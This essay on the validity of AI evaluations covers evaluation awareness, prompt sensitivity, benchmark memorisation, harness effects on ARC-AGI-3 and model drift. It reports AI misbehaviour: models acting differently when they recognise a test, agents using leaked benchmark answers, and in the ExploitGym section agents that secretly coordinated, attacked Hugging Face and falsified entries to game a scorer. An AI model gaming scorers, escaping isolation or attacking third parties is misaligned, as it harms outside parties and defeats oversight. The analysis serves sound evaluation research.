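The model stated awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, while a method based on its activations found a clear signal in 6.8%. Counted by transcript, the method found signs of awareness in about 29%. Reading only the text would have missed most of the turns that the method found. But the method found no clear signal in most of the turns where the model did mention a test (0.8% of all turns). Either the method misses many cases, or the model sometimes writes about being tested without the internal state that the method detects.

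The evidence for later models is similar but less precise. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 4.8 stated awareness more often than two recent predecessors, but data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness. It adds that most of the evaluating models come from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

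**Effects on behaviour.** Anthropic says that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. In an earlier experiment, its researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness, and the model became modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful operator instructions (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may behave better when it registers a test, in which case tests make it look safer than it is. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same with a real user.

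Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by suppressing the same representations while the model handles realistic requests that it doesn't take for tests. If the first explanation is right, this should change little, because there is little awareness to suppress. However, thezvi reports that the intervention reduced stated awareness without much effect on unstated awareness, at least on some measures, so it may not have removed the awareness it targeted.

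The size of the effect varies across other experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness had little causal effect on how models with public parameters behaved in benchmarks. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

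Developers can also monitor real use. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This avoids much of the problem with tests, but the rate is hard to interpret because most requests give a model no reason to try such things. If only one output in a thousand came from a situation that did, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 10% in those situations. The rate also excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

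### Failing under one prompt

A model may give the wrong answer because of how a question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge transcripts from two benchmarks, one on repairing software and one on professional work. It classified at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when they asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts.

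Both benchmarks contain realistic work, so "to accomplish a practical task" is a reasonable answer to a question about motivation, even if the task also serves as a test. Someone who asked only about motivation might have concluded from such answers that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise the benchmarks. The second result doesn't prove that the model is good at recognising tests, because a model that calls everything a test would score 100% on these transcripts. Measuring that ability requires including real interactions, and with them GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.83.

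Failure under one prompt shows only that this prompt didn't produce the right answer. The case that a model can't do the task is stronger if it fails under many varied prompts, and stronger still if researchers can show that the necessary information never reached it. But when researchers try many prompts, some will do well by luck. Li and colleagues chose the best set of up to five questions from a list of 20, which allows 21,699 combinations, so they checked the chosen questions on transcripts they hadn't used to select them. Claude Opus 4.6 still reached 0.90 on those transcripts.

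### Succeeding on familiar material

Success is also ambiguous if the model saw the test, or something close to it, during training, because it may then produce the right answer without using the evidence in front of it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for this in SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix faults in public software projects. The researchers gave models the description of a fault, but not the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on projects in the benchmark, but only 53% on projects outside it.

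This is a removal test, like asking about an X-ray without sending one. The models may have remembered the particular faults, or just known how these popular projects arrange their files. The 53% result also shows that descriptions often contain enough information to identify the file. The 23-point gap therefore suggests that memory helped, but doesn't measure how much. In either case, a correct answer doesn't show that the model located the fault by examining the code.

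But a model that answered from memory or from a leaked answer may still be able to solve the problem without it. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and sometimes the benchmark's answers are on the web too. Anthropic found 11 problems that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in an unintended way. When the researchers blocked the leaks and ran these problems again, the agents still solved eight. The agents had access to the leaked answers during the test rather than in training, but the inference is the same. In a separate run with a single agent, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning the problems, which was cautious but may have underestimated the agent's ability.

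### One model and two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent must work out the rules and goal for itself. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

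| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness affects the score far more. With the Standard harness, Astra has to write down anything it will need later, and it carries those notes through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. At maximum effort, using the Provider Adapter raises the score by 36 points.

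We can write what the harness passes on as $H(h)$, where $h$ is everything that has happened so far, including the model's own earlier reasoning. The whole system then chooses its next action with probability

$$\Pi(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid H(h)),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of the model itself. The model can't respond to anything in the history that the harness leaves out. The score measures $\Pi$, so it belongs to the model and harness together. This is as true of 62.7% as of 99.9%, since a minimal harness still decides what the model remembers.

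ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Both aims are sensible, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9% without mentioning the harness in its opening summary. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW's own reporters, then compared that score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

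Sol's own low scores came partly from its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support it.

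### When the system changes between tests

A customer who tests a commercial model and uses it a month later may be using a different system. The company can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or change how much of a conversation the harness keeps, all without changing the product's name. Moore's and Angluin's methods for identifying a machine both assume that the machine doesn't change during the experiment.

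In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. But all their test numbers were prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same fall without getting any worse at telling primes from other numbers. When they added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is still a large change. The first figures had mixed a change in sensitivity with a change in criterion.

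Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions. When a company offers only the current version, customers can record the date and version of every test and regularly repeat a fixed set of questions. The set has to be fairly large. If each test used 100 new questions, chance could easily explain a fall from 80% to 70%, but with 400, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Even a large set will miss changes that affect only questions outside it.

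### What a group of agents took their situation to be

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated what the agents had been trying to do. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

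They concluded that the agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. The agents had quickly found answers that would have passed, but a published description of the benchmark led them to expect a check on how they got those answers. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents therefore spent days trying to learn about the scorer and make their answers look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face seems mainly to have been part of that effort.

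The agents' mistake about the scoring strengthens the inference, because their behaviour makes more sense given what they believed than given the facts. If they had known how the scoring really worked, they could simply have submitted their answers. Their written reasoning and their messages to one another support the same conclusion. Written reasoning can leave out what drives a model's choices, but here it fits with what the agents did, since some risked failing their own tasks to find out more about the scorer for the others.

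Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate these cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. There was far too much to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it.

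The investigators call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. The analysis classified 97 of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check those classifications in detail. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so they couldn't question it or test whether new agents would still show interest in the scorer if told that nobody would check their methods.

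The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. So these agents noticed that they were in a test and behaved badly anyway, which shows that evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is.

### Crediting a system with too much or too little

Researchers of animal behaviour have long argued about two opposite errors. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, which guards against assuming that animals think like people. A century later, the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. People can make both errors when interpreting the same result from an AI system.

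Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels it played at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI explains that models receive each frame as text, whereas people look at coloured pictures. The result is good evidence that the system can work out the rules of these games and plan ahead, but not that it sees as people do, or at all.

Crediting a system with human-like perception leads people to rely on it where it will fail. A hospital might buy a model because it answers questions about X-rays well, without finding out that it gets many of the answers from the wording of the questions. The hospital should first test the model with no X-ray, and then with another patient's X-ray.

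The opposite error is to deny a capacity because the system performs badly in an unsuitable test or succeeds in an unfamiliar way. Sol's 13.3% was not its limit, since it did better after two settings were changed. If the missed capacity is dangerous, such as breaking into computers, a developer may release the model with too few safeguards, and customers may then find a harness that brings the capacity out. Before treating a failure as a limit, the developer should try different prompts and harnesses, including the ones customers will use.

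How much evidence to demand depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that wrongly trusting a model to read X-rays would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. A hospital should then use the model only if there is more than a 90% chance that it can do the job. If wrongly assuming that a model can't break into computers would do nine times as much harm as wrongly assuming that it can, its developer should add safeguards once there is more than a 10% chance that it can.
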